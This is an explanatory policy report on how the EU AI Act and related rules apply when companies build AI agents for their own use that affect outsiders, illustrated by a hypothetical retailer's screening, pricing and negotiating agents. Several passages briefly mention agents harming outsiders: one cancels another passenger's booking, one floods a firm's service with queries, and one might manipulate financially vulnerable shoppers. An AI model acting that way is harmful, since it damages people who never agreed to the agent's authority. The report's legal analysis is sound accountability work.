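# Accountability when companies use AI agents on outsiders without selling them

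## What does it mean to use an AI agent on outsiders without selling it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending offers, ranking people or changing prices, with limited human direction. Many companies buy their agents from a vendor. Others build one, or have one built, and keep it for their own use, so no one sells it. An own-use agent can still affect people outside the company, such as an applicant who ranks low, a customer who sees a higher price or a supplier who gets a worse deal. Much of product law starts to apply when somebody sells or releases a product. An own-use agent may never be sold or released, and the people it affects then depend on whatever other rules apply.

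### Agents, outsiders and scope triggers

EU law does not define "AI agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a guidance page on the EU's 2024 AI regulation, reports broad agreement that an agent, at a minimum, takes in information from its environment and carries out actions that may affect it. The AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category, but the Commission considers the Act's general definitions broad enough to cover them.

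The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, makes a similar distinction in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). It counts any system that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, including recommender systems without a language model, but excludes systems that only look things up. It also describes five levels of increasing autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. An assistant proposes steps and leaves a person to carry them out, while an operator handles a limited workflow from start to finish once someone has authorised it. In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at those two levels. The two blur in practice, because a ranking that a busy recruiter always follows has much the same effect as a decision.

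An outsider is a person or firm that an AI agent affects but that neither runs nor bought the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that places orders for a company. An order changes the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue and the manufacturer's cash, but none of those firms helped decide to give the agent its authority. Individuals can be outsiders too. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) mentions a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel.

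Outsiders are easily confused with users, and most statistics count users. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Employees were the main users of 52% of the agents, and outside customers of 40%. Agents used by employees can still affect outsiders. For example, one team's agent prepares paperwork for clinicians and obtains approval from insurers. Its users are medical staff, but if it makes a mistake, the patient presumably has to wait.

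A scope trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply. Suppose a screening agent wrongly rejects a job applicant. If the trigger is a sale, the duties began months earlier and fell on the vendor. If it is first use, they began on the day the employer switched the agent on. If it is a decision about a person, they began with the rejection. A trigger based on effects would also protect people the agent made no decision about, such as the owner of a website that slows down because the agent sends it too many requests.

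### A retailer with three agents

A hypothetical retailer is established in the EU and also trades in Colorado, so both EU and Colorado law may apply to it. It runs three AI agents. A screening agent ranks job applications and rejects the lowest-ranked. A pricing agent sets an individual price for each shopper in the online store. A negotiating agent exchanges offers with small suppliers and closes deals within limits the purchasing department chose.

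In the bought version of the example, the retailer gets all three agents as finished products from software vendors. In the in-house version, its own engineers build them on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) licensed from an AI company, and no other firm ever uses these agents. The people affected cannot tell the two versions apart, since an applicant, for example, gets the same rejection email either way.

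### Four arrangements, from buying to building

Some cases fall between buying a system outright and building it entirely in-house. For each, it helps to ask what has never been transferred from one party to another.

| Arrangement | What the company gets from others | What no one has sold |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a bought tool | A finished agent | Nothing |
| It adapts a bought tool | A finished agent, which it then changes | The changed version |
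| It builds its own agent on a licensed model | A model | The agent |
| It is itself the model's developer | Hardware, data and other inputs | The agent and, before any release, the model |

Adaptation is the hardest of these to define. If the retailer buys a screening tool and then rewrites its criteria or retrains it on past hires, the vendor tested a different agent from the one the retailer now runs.

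Building on a licensed model is probably the usual way to make an agent. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 70% of the deployed agents ran on off-the-shelf models that the teams steered through written instructions, without retraining. The deploying company therefore does buy something, but only a component of the agent. That sale offers outsiders little reassurance if Shi and DiFranzo are right that an agent's behaviour comes from the software around the model, which sets the tools it can call, its permissions, and the points at which it must stop and wait for approval. A model can do well in tests while the company that deploys it gives it far too much access, which the model's seller never sees.

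In the last arrangement, an AI developer uses its own model in its own business. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, describes such use in developers' human resources, legal and research departments. It may be permanent, or it may last a few months before a public release, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months. A developer that screens its own job applicants with an unreleased model is in the same position as the retailer, except that no one outside the company has examined even the model. Pistillo treats the AI Act's application to such use as an open question.

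There is little data on how firms get their AI agents. *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses for the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) in spring 2025, found only 59 that used agentic AI. Of these, 65% had bought a ready-made system, 12% had built one or adapted existing software in-house, and 10% had paid an outside firm to develop one. The rest did not know. These figures suggest that only a minority of firms using agents had built them themselves or had them built, but 59 firms are too few for the exact shares to mean much, and the 12% includes firms that only adapted existing software.

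The same survey found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or roughly one business in a hundred overall. That figure is old for this technology. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on a Eurobarometer survey of October 2026, which found that 42% of the small and mid-sized EU companies it covered used AI or algorithmic management, a category that includes much simpler software than agents. Their most common use, at 47%, was customer service and client relations, which involves dealing with outsiders. The companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. Neither survey counts agents that companies built for themselves and used on outsiders, so the size of the problem is unknown.

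### Why duties attach at sale

Product law regulates toy safety by setting conditions for manufacturers rather than inspecting every nursery, and the reasons for this apply fairly well to software.

The main reason to regulate AI products at the point of sale is that one vendor can supply many companies. If a vendor of screening software serves a thousand employers and has to find and remove a fault before it sells, all thousand get the corrected product, and the authority has only one company to inspect, usually the one that understands the product best. Sale is also a natural deadline, because just before it the product is close to its final form and has not yet hurt anyone. The seller can then test it, and the authority can demand evidence or keep it off the market.

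Buyers also do some of the checking, by trying products, comparing them, complaining and switching suppliers. In interviews for the DSIT survey, a small retail business that was planning to adopt AI said it would usually begin with a "quick, easy, cheap test". Someone at a mid-sized hotel or catering firm expected the owner to approve a £50,000 purchase if it would save £100,000 within two years.

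A buyer that tests a screening agent for savings may not find out that it turns away good applicants over fifty. Buyers protect outsiders only partly, and only because their interests happen to overlap. Employers want to avoid discrimination suits, for example, so a careful one will ask the vendor for evidence. The case for regulating at sale therefore rests more on the upstream control and the check before release than on buyers' own testing.

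### What an own-use agent lacks

When the retailer develops its pricing agent in-house, the people who build it, approve it and profit from it all work for the same company. They may be scrupulous, but because the retailer isn't buying the agent from a vendor, nobody with separate interests and a contract examines it.

Economists would call the incentive problem an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the transaction. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this for security breaches that a company's AI makes possible. Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *L* the company's own loss, and *e* the loss to others as a multiple of *L*. The company weighs an expected loss of *pL*, while the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is (1 + *e*)*pL*. With a one-in-ten chance of a breach, a company loss of €1 million and an *e* of 2, the company counts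 €100,000 of a total expected loss of €300,000. It may therefore deploy more AI than is best for society. The formula ties the outsiders' loss to the company's, which suits a breach that hurts everyone at once. It fits wrongful rejections badly, because the retailer loses next to nothing when it turns away a good applicant, while the applicant loses a job. A company that buys its agent has the same incentive problem, but duties on the vendor can correct for some of it before the agent arrives.

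Without a sale, there is also no vendor paperwork. A vendor gives its customers instructions, statements about accuracy and known limits, and contractual promises. Someone who later challenges a decision can, at least in principle, compare what the vendor said the tool was for with what the retailer did with it. An in-house team may not write any such documents, and those it does write are for its own use. Three quarters of the teams in the study by Pan and colleagues used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or A/B tests. An A/B test compares two versions of a system in live use, so testing a pricing agent this way means testing it on shoppers.

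There is also no release, so there is no event for a regulator to notice and no date when a check is due. This matters more for agents than for toys, because a team that steers its agent through written instructions can change the agent's behaviour by editing a few lines of text. The retailer's negotiating agent could become much tougher on suppliers overnight, with no outward sign of the change.

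An own-use agent is harder to govern in some respects but easier in others. Selling an agent spreads responsibility around. The DRCF paper describes a "many hands problem", in which accountability splits between the model's provider, the provider of the finished system and the company that deploys it, and each can blame the others. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, want EU law to keep employers responsible for vendors' software for much the same reason. A retailer that built its own agent has fewer people to blame, and it can correct a fault the same day without waiting for a supplier. Responsibility is therefore easier to assign, but only once somebody outside the company knows there is a problem.

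### Three kinds of gap

An outsider can end up without protection in different ways, and the cures differ as well.

A coverage gap exists where no rule applies to the agent. For example, if the only relevant law protected human beings, a supplier that is a limited company could lose its contract because of the negotiating agent and have no law to invoke. Aloisi and De Stefano see such gaps for workers, who are closer to the company than most outsiders: the AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation and its directive on platform work each protect workers, but none covers every tool that manages people in ordinary jobs. A different scope trigger could close a coverage gap.

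It would not fix a duty gap, where a rule applies but requires little that helps the outsider. A law might require the retailer to tell shoppers that an algorithm sets their prices, but still let the retailer charge any price the algorithm generates. Aloisi and De Stefano give the example of a system that complies with data protection law but imposes unreasonable targets on staff.

A remedy gap exists where the company has a duty but the outsider cannot discover the breach, prove it or obtain redress. An applicant whom the screening agent unlawfully marks down for her age may get a standard rejection email and never learn that an agent read her application. Firms can face the same gap. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it down for everyone else. That company can see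 the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it. Liability is of little use in such a case because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, it works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor.

The records that would allow such tracing often exist, but the company holds them. Shi and DiFranzo note that a company can have a complete technical log of what its agent did while the person affected has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found monitoring records clearly visible in 37 of them. A way for users or affected people to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one. Companies may have complaint procedures that they do not publish, so these counts describe what the field writes down rather than what every company does. *Between Niti and Nyaya*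 (2026) examined governance documents, including reports from California and Washington state, and identified no instrument in effect among them that gives a claimant an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, to challenge its role or to have its error corrected.

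## Does the EU AI Act cover an agent that a company builds for itself?

The EU AI Act almost certainly covers an agent that an ordinary company, such as the retailer, builds for itself. The Act imposes duties on companies that place an AI system on the market or put one into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". A retailer that builds a screening agent and never sells it therefore comes under the Act when it first uses the agent in the EU. The answer is less certain for the general-purpose model inside the agent, and for AI companies that use their own unreleased models.

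Even if the Act covers the retailer's agents, it may impose few duties. The heaviest duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and being covered does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

### Scope and definitions

Article 2(1) lists who the Act covers. Point (a), in the amended text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union. It covers providers of general-purpose models only if they place those models on the market. Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the Union. Point (c) covers providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output is used in the Union.

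The European Commission's *Article 3* defines these terms in full. The table shortens the definitions and applies them to a screening agent that the retailer's own engineers build.

| Term | Meaning in short | The in-house screening agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, Article 3(3) | Whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name | The retailer, whose engineers built it |
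| Deployer, Article 3(4) | Whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in private life | The retailer, whose recruiters use it |
| Placing on the market, Article 3(9) and (10) | The first time anyone supplies the system, as part of a business activity, for distribution or use on the Union market | Probably never happens |
| Putting into service, Article 3(11) | Supplying the system for first use, either to a deployer or for the company's own use in the Union, for its intended purpose | Happens when the recruiters start using it |

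The retailer is therefore both the provider and the deployer of its agent. Hiring a software studio to write the agent would not change this, because a company that commissions a system can also be its provider. If the retailer buys a finished tool, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is normally only a deployer. A company that builds its own agent therefore has more obligations under the Act than one that buys an agent, even though it has sold nothing.

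A company could argue that it isn't a provider, because a provider puts a system into service "under its own name or trademark" and an internal tool may have no brand. But few internal tools are branded, so if a court accepted this argument, the words "for own use" would cover very little.

"Intended purpose" is harder to apply to an agent built in-house. The Act defines it by what the provider states in instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and an in-house team may have written none of these. Pistillo suggests that if a provider meant to deploy a system internally, internal deployment is its intended purpose. This seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid the Act by not writing anything down.

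The drafting history also favours coverage. The European Parliament's negotiating text, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, referred to own use "on the Union market". The adopted Act has "in the Union" instead, which makes it harder to argue that own use must involve a market. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but kept this wording. In Article 3, it changed only the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company size.

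The Commission reads the words the same way. Its February 2025 guidelines on the practices that the Act prohibits treat in-house development and deployment as "putting into service", according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* (2025). The guidelines are not binding and concern the prohibitions, but the Act has only one definition of "putting into service".

### Own use in older product law

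The AI Act took much of this vocabulary from EU product safety law, which had to deal with unsold products long before AI agents. The Commission explains that law in its 2022 handbook, the *Blue Guide*. In the passages Pistillo quotes, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it in the Union for its intended purpose. The *Blue Guide* adds that this trigger extends product rules beyond the moment a product is made available. A rule that includes the trigger can therefore apply to a product at first use, whereas a rule based only on market placement requires that the product be supplied.

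What counts as a supply in the course of business is less settled. The *Blue Guide* describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, which normally means providing them to somebody else. The EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation goes further. Its definition expressly includes use in the trader's own business, so a trader can be acting commercially without selling the goods on.

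Pistillo uses the deforestation rule to support a broad reading of the AI Act, but the rule can also support a narrow one. Its definition of commercial activity includes a company's own use, so lawmakers evidently knew how to write the definition that way when they wanted to. In the AI Act, they instead included own use in the definition of "putting into service". That choice brings in-house systems within the Act, but makes it harder to say that their builders have placed them on the market.

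### Four routes into the Act

Pistillo sets out four readings that would bring internal use within the Act, but calls the question open because the Act has no clear statement on internal use. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, expressly requires large AI developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. Pistillo's analysis is mainly about AI developers, but the four readings also apply, with less doubt, to a retailer that builds its own agent.

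The strongest route to coverage is that the company puts the agent into service for its own use. The weak point is that the Act defines putting into service in terms of "supply", a word it does not define and which usually implies a recipient. Pistillo points to other EU product laws that define making a product available as supplying it, and infers that supplying a system can mean making it available, including to one's own staff. The Act's definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between internal and external users. Even without these arguments, "for own use" would mean nothing if a company could not supply itself.

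**Using a system as a deployer.** The definition of a deployer covers any kind of professional use and doesn't require the system to come from someone else, so a company in the EU that runs its own agent is plainly a deployer. The own-use reading still matters for such a company, because being a deployer brings only a deployer's duties. If a court rejected that reading, the retailer's screening agent would have a deployer but no provider, and nobody would have to do the testing and documentation that the Act requires before a high-risk system is first used.

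Point (c) covers foreign companies when their AI system's output is used in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a developer that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with its staff in the EU. The wording fits that case well. It also fits an American company whose agent in Ohio ranks applicants for its recruiters in Dublin.

The Act's words about output used in the EU fit less well if the company rejects an applicant in Dublin for a job in Ohio. Recruiters use the agent's ranking in Ohio, and only its effect reaches Ireland. A court could treat the rejection email as output used in Ireland, but the Act refers to where the output is used, not where it does harm.

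Article 2(1)(g) also lists "affected persons that are located in the Union". This lets the Act give rights to the applicant in Dublin, but it does not make the Ohio company a provider or a deployer. The adopted Act does not define an affected person. The Parliament's text defined one as any natural person or group of persons subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system, which would apparently have excluded a supplier that is a limited company.

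On one reading of the Act, a company places a system on the market when it makes the system available to its own staff for business purposes. Pistillo concedes that this may not be the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and that the only difference from "putting into service" would be that placing on the market is limited to business settings. The Act's distinction between use "in the Union" and use "on the Union market" would also lose most of its purpose.

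Pistillo finds support for the view that the Act covers such agents in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. The example offers only limited support because it concerns models rather than systems and includes only internal processes that matter to third parties or to people's rights.

The own-use route already makes the retailer a provider of the screening agent, whether or not this last reading is correct. But the reading matters a great deal for general-purpose models, because the Act gives them no own-use route.

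### The research exception

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a company developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. None of the retailer's agents qualifies. Even if the retailer described its pricing agent as an experiment in consumer behaviour, it would still be selling goods at the prices the agent set, so research would not be the only purpose. Recital 25 of the Act's preamble confirms that any other system remains subject to the Act even if someone uses it for research.

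The exception matters more to AI developers, because using AI to build better AI can look like research. The Act does not define scientific research, but Recital 25 distinguishes it from product-oriented research. To find the boundary, Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve a process, and can run in a pilot plant or at full production scale.

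Applied to AI, this gives two tests, scale and purpose. A model that researchers train to misbehave, to study the fault in a controlled setting, would probably count as scientific. Work on using graphics processors more efficiently would count as product-oriented.

Neither test is firm, because some pure science is enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and a finding from basic research may end up in the next commercial model. The preamble to the EU's data protection regulation also describes scientific research much more broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A court might prefer that description to an analogy with chemicals measured in tonnes.

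This uncertainty poses less risk to outsiders than it might seem. If a developer uses the same model for research and for screening job applicants, the model fails the sole-purpose test however a court defines science. It is less clear how the exception applies to a general model inside a system built only for research. The exception refers to systems "or" models, and Pistillo considers it an open question whether one could be exempt without the other.

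### Tests on real people

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company markets a system or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that this is more a matter of timing than an exception, because the Act starts to apply when a system is deployed, whether inside the company or outside it. The exclusion presumably covers planning an experiment, but it remains unclear whether it covers every stage of training.

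A company generally cannot stay in that earlier period by calling its first months of use a pilot, because under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary use outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This testing counts as putting the system into service unless the company meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60.

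If the retailer tests its screening agent on old applications whose outcomes it already knows, that is ordinary development and the exclusion applies, but so does data protection law. If the retailer lets the agent reject a few hundred new applicants to see how well it works, it is testing in real-world conditions. Unless it meets the conditions for such tests, it has probably put the agent into service, whatever it calls the project. The Act also defines informed consent for people who take part in these tests, and applicants who don't know about the pilot haven't given that consent.

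### Why general-purpose models are different

Article 3(11) defines "putting into service", which includes supply for own use, only for AI systems, and Article 2(1)(a) covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. Based on the articles alone, a company that trains such a model and never releases it may owe none of the duties for models, although it would still be the provider of any agent it built on the model.

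Most companies will never have this problem, because training a general-purpose model is expensive and most in-house models are too narrow to count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rough threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) in training, and the model must also be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above the threshold still doesn't count if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a model that was trained with ten times the threshold amount but only transcribes speech. A model that the retailer trained only to rank applications would probably be excluded for the same reason.

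For companies that do train general-purpose models, the most important text is Recital 97, in the Act's preamble. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a provider's duties for a model begin when it places the model on the market. The model also counts as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and markets that system or puts it into service. An AI company that builds its own model into a screening agent and starts using the agent would therefore have the duties for models as well as those for systems.

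Pistillo finds this the most persuasive way to bring internal models within the Act, because a model needs tools and permissions before it can do much, and once it has them it is part of a system. An example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. The company used it to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of the Gemini models.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes the first version of Pistillo's analysis. It lists the lack of an own-use route for models as an objection to coverage but does not find it persuasive, for the same reason.

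The 2026 version adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would cover weaker models and miss the most capable ones. This is odd only if excluding the model also excludes the agent built on it, and nothing in the articles requires that. If it doesn't, the Act still covers the agent, and only the separate duties for the model are lost.

### A test based on effects

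Recital 97 also exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

The exemption applies only if the process is not essential to something the company provides to third parties and does not affect people's rights. If either condition is not met, the duties apply.

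The Commission's guidelines turn this exemption into a positive rule. One example they give of placing a model on the market is using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties "or that affect the rights of natural persons in the Union". The Commission added the words "in the Union". The example applies even if the model is not part of a system, although this makes little difference for agents, which are systems anyway.

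EU policy on AI can therefore already cover a model because of its effects on outsiders. Under the Commission's rule, a company can be treated as placing a model on the market because of those effects, even if it supplies the model to no one.

Suppose that an AI company uses its own unreleased model to run versions of the retailer's three agents:

- **Screening** would very probably meet the test. An applicant has rights to equal treatment and data protection, and a ranking that decides who gets an interview can affect both.
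- **Pricing** probably would too, since a shop has to set prices in order to sell. The argument from rights is weaker, because a shopper who pays more has lost money but has not necessarily had a right affected.
- **Negotiating** is the least certain. A supplier that is a limited company is not a natural person. Buying stock for resale looks essential to the company's service, while buying office chairs does not, so two suppliers who received the same treatment could get different answers.

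These distinctions may not matter for the most capable models. Recital 97 adds that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The word "always" appears to override the exemption for internal processes. If it does, a leading developer that used such a model only to buy office supplies could still owe those duties.

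The duties on providers of general-purpose models are of limited use to the people affected, because none of them requires providers to tell an applicant why an agent rejected her. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

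### How much weight a recital can bear

A recital explains a law but does not have the force of an article. Pistillo cites a 1989 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a recital may help interpret a rule, and later cases for the principle that a recital cannot depart from the law's provisions. Pistillo applies this principle to conclude that Article 2(6) prevails over Recital 109. The recital appears to exempt anyone who merely uses a general-purpose model for scientific research, while the article requires that someone also developed the model for that purpose.

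The same objection could apply to Recital 97. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), a company places a model on the Union market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use, as part of its commercial activity. If those words can cover a company's use of a model in its own business, the recital only explains them. Otherwise, it would add a trigger that the articles lack, and a court could refuse to apply it. For models, the recital therefore depends on the reading of market placement that looked strained and unnecessary for systems.

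A court could rule either way. The recital is specific, and lawmakers adopted it together with the articles, which suggests that they thought the definition was wide enough. But they wrote "for own use" into the definition in Article 3(11) and did not do so for models, so an AI company that wanted to contest duties for a purely internal model would have a respectable argument.

The Commission's guidelines cannot settle this, because they state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter in practice, because the Commission alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models and intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines. It has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A developer that relies on the narrower reading therefore risks a fine and would have to persuade the Court that the Commission is wrong.

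### The retailer's position

Most of these doubts concern companies that train their own general-purpose models. The retailer licenses one, which makes its position simpler.

| Arrangement | Role for the agent | Who is normally the provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer uses a bought agent | Deployer | The model's developer |
| Retailer changes a bought agent | Deployer, and possibly provider | The model's developer |
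| Retailer builds an agent on a licensed model | Provider and deployer | The model's developer |
| AI company uses an agent built on its own model | Provider and deployer | The AI company, if Recital 97 holds |

In the example, if the retailer buys the three agents, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The retailer is both provider and deployer of each agent if it builds them itself. This includes the negotiating agent, because the own-use trigger does not depend on whether the outsiders are people or companies.

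If the retailer substantially modifies an agent it bought, it can become the agent's provider as well as its deployer. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Rewriting a screening tool's criteria might qualify.

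When another company becomes the provider under Article 25, the 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A retailer that ignores such a term could have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

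The threshold for becoming a provider by adapting a model is much higher. The European Commission treats a company that modifies another firm's general-purpose model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough guide is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retraining a large language model on the retailer's past hiring decisions would use a tiny fraction of that. It might still make the agent behave very differently towards applicants, but the rules on systems would cover that.

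If the developer's licence clearly excludes use of the model in the EU and the retailer builds an agent on it there anyway, the guidelines treat the retailer as the provider of the model as well. The retailer would then have to provide documentation about how the developer trained the model, and it is unlikely to have that information.

The Act may also cover some of the retailer's business in Colorado. Point (b) covers a deployer established in the Union, without any stated limit on where it uses the agent or whom the agent affects. If the European company itself screens applicants in Denver, it appears to be a deployer under the Act even for those applications. If a separate American subsidiary runs the agent and nobody uses the output in the Union, the Act probably does not apply. In either case, the applicants in Denver are not "affected persons" located in the Union, so they may have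 no rights under the Act even if the company has duties.

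## What must the company do for outsiders under the AI Act?

The AI Act requires very little for most agents that a company uses on outsiders. It bans a few harmful practices and requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Almost all other protections an outsider might want, such as notice that an agent helped decide her case or an explanation of the decision, depend on whether the agent is high-risk. The screening agent is probably the only one of the retailer's three agents that is high-risk, and the high-risk duties do not apply to it before 2 December 2027.

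### When an agent is high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that needs a safety check by an outside body. This does not apply to the retailer. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

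An agent working in one of these areas is high-risk under this route only if its use is listed for that area, however many people it affects. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list is exhaustive. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses through secondary legislation.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, expected the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December, so the examples below could still change.

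Under Annex III, an agent's class depends on its intended purpose. The provider sets that purpose and must classify the system before marketing it or putting it into service.

### Companies that classify their own agents

A vendor of software that screens job applicants has to describe its product to customers, so it can hardly deny that the tool is for recruitment if it wants to advertise better hiring. A retailer that builds the same agent for its own use describes it only to its own staff. The retailer writes the statement of purpose and then uses it to decide whether the Act's heaviest duties apply.

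Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other material promotes them. The retailer therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by calling its screening agent a "document assistant" while still using it to rank applicants. But this test compares a provider's documents, and an in-house team may have few, so the company's actual use of the agent is probably better evidence.

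Market surveillance authorities, which enforce these rules, can re-examine a classification, order the provider to comply and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. They can do this only if they know that the agent exists. A provider must register high-risk systems in an EU database, along with systems that fall under Annex III but qualify for an exemption. If the retailer concludes that its agent falls outside Annex III altogether, it has nothing to register and no duty under Article 6 to record its reasons, which saves it the most work but also makes its conclusion the hardest for anyone else to check.

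### The screening agent

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Commission interprets this broadly in its draft because hiring is the main way into the labour market and employers know much more about the process than applicants do. A system that appreciably influences the final decision can be high-risk even if it doesn't make that decision.

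| Recruitment tool | Position in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Ranks candidates or sorts them by how well they fit the job | High-risk |
| Scores applicants' answers in an online assessment | High-risk |
| Runs background checks and gives each applicant a risk score | High-risk |
| Uses personal characteristics to choose who sees a job advertisement | High-risk |
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Listed use, but exempt |
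| Checks a professional licence against an official register | Listed use, but exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Listed use, but exempt |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Not a listed use |
| Helps a candidate adapt her own CV to a vacancy | Not a listed use |

The first row describes the retailer's agent almost exactly. The agent would be high-risk even if a recruiter approved every rejection. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, sums this up as no "human-in-the-loop exemption". In the Commission's example, recruiters can override a ranking tool's results, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are the main input to their decisions.

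**The exemption.** Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that meets at least one of four conditions. The system must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

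The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. A provider cannot exempt a system just because it believes the system is harmless. But a system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents its reasons and registers the system. The law firm Cooley reports that the Commission wanted the 2026 amendments to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form.

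The screening agent does not qualify for the exemption, for two reasons. First, ranking applicants involves a judgement about them, so the task is neither procedural nor merely preparatory. Second, the agent profiles applicants when it predicts which of them will make good sales assistants, and the exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate things like a person's reliability or performance at work.

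Small differences in function can determine whether other recruitment tools are high-risk. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but it is high-risk if it determines the necessary qualifications itself, because those requirements affect who can get the job.

**Linked agents.** The retailer could also use one agent to extract information from CVs, another to score the applicants and a third to send the emails. It might then argue that the first and third do only clerical work. But the draft guidelines, which expressly mention agentic systems, treat linked systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The extraction agent would lose the exemption it might have had on its own, because its output is used to score applicants. A separate tool that only books interviews could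 keep its exemption.

### The pricing agent

Annex III mentions pricing only in point 5(c), which covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance. An agent that sets prices in an ordinary online shop is therefore very unlikely to be high-risk, even if it charges every shopper a different price.

The draft guidelines make a similar distinction for a ride-hailing platform. An agent that sets drivers' pay is high-risk because pay is a term of their work, while an agent that sets passengers' fares need not be high-risk. Annex III concentrates on decisions that can seriously harm one person, such as losing a job or being unable to get a loan. An agent that overcharges a million shoppers by €2 each does €2 million of damage without seriously harming any one of them.

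The retailer's agent could become high-risk if the shop offered credit and the agent judged whether each shopper was likely to repay, as well as setting prices. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. It includes a system that evaluates creditworthiness and sets prices in one process, but not a separate pricing system that only uses the score. The Commission would limit point 5(b) to essential services, which include ordinary loans but not premium credit cards or travel loans. It is unclear whether credit for a new sofa would count.

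The Act's prohibitions apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. Both have applied since February 2025. A pricing agent that identified shoppers in financial trouble and pressured them into ruinous purchases might break these rules. One that only charged higher prices to people who seemed willing to pay them probably would not.

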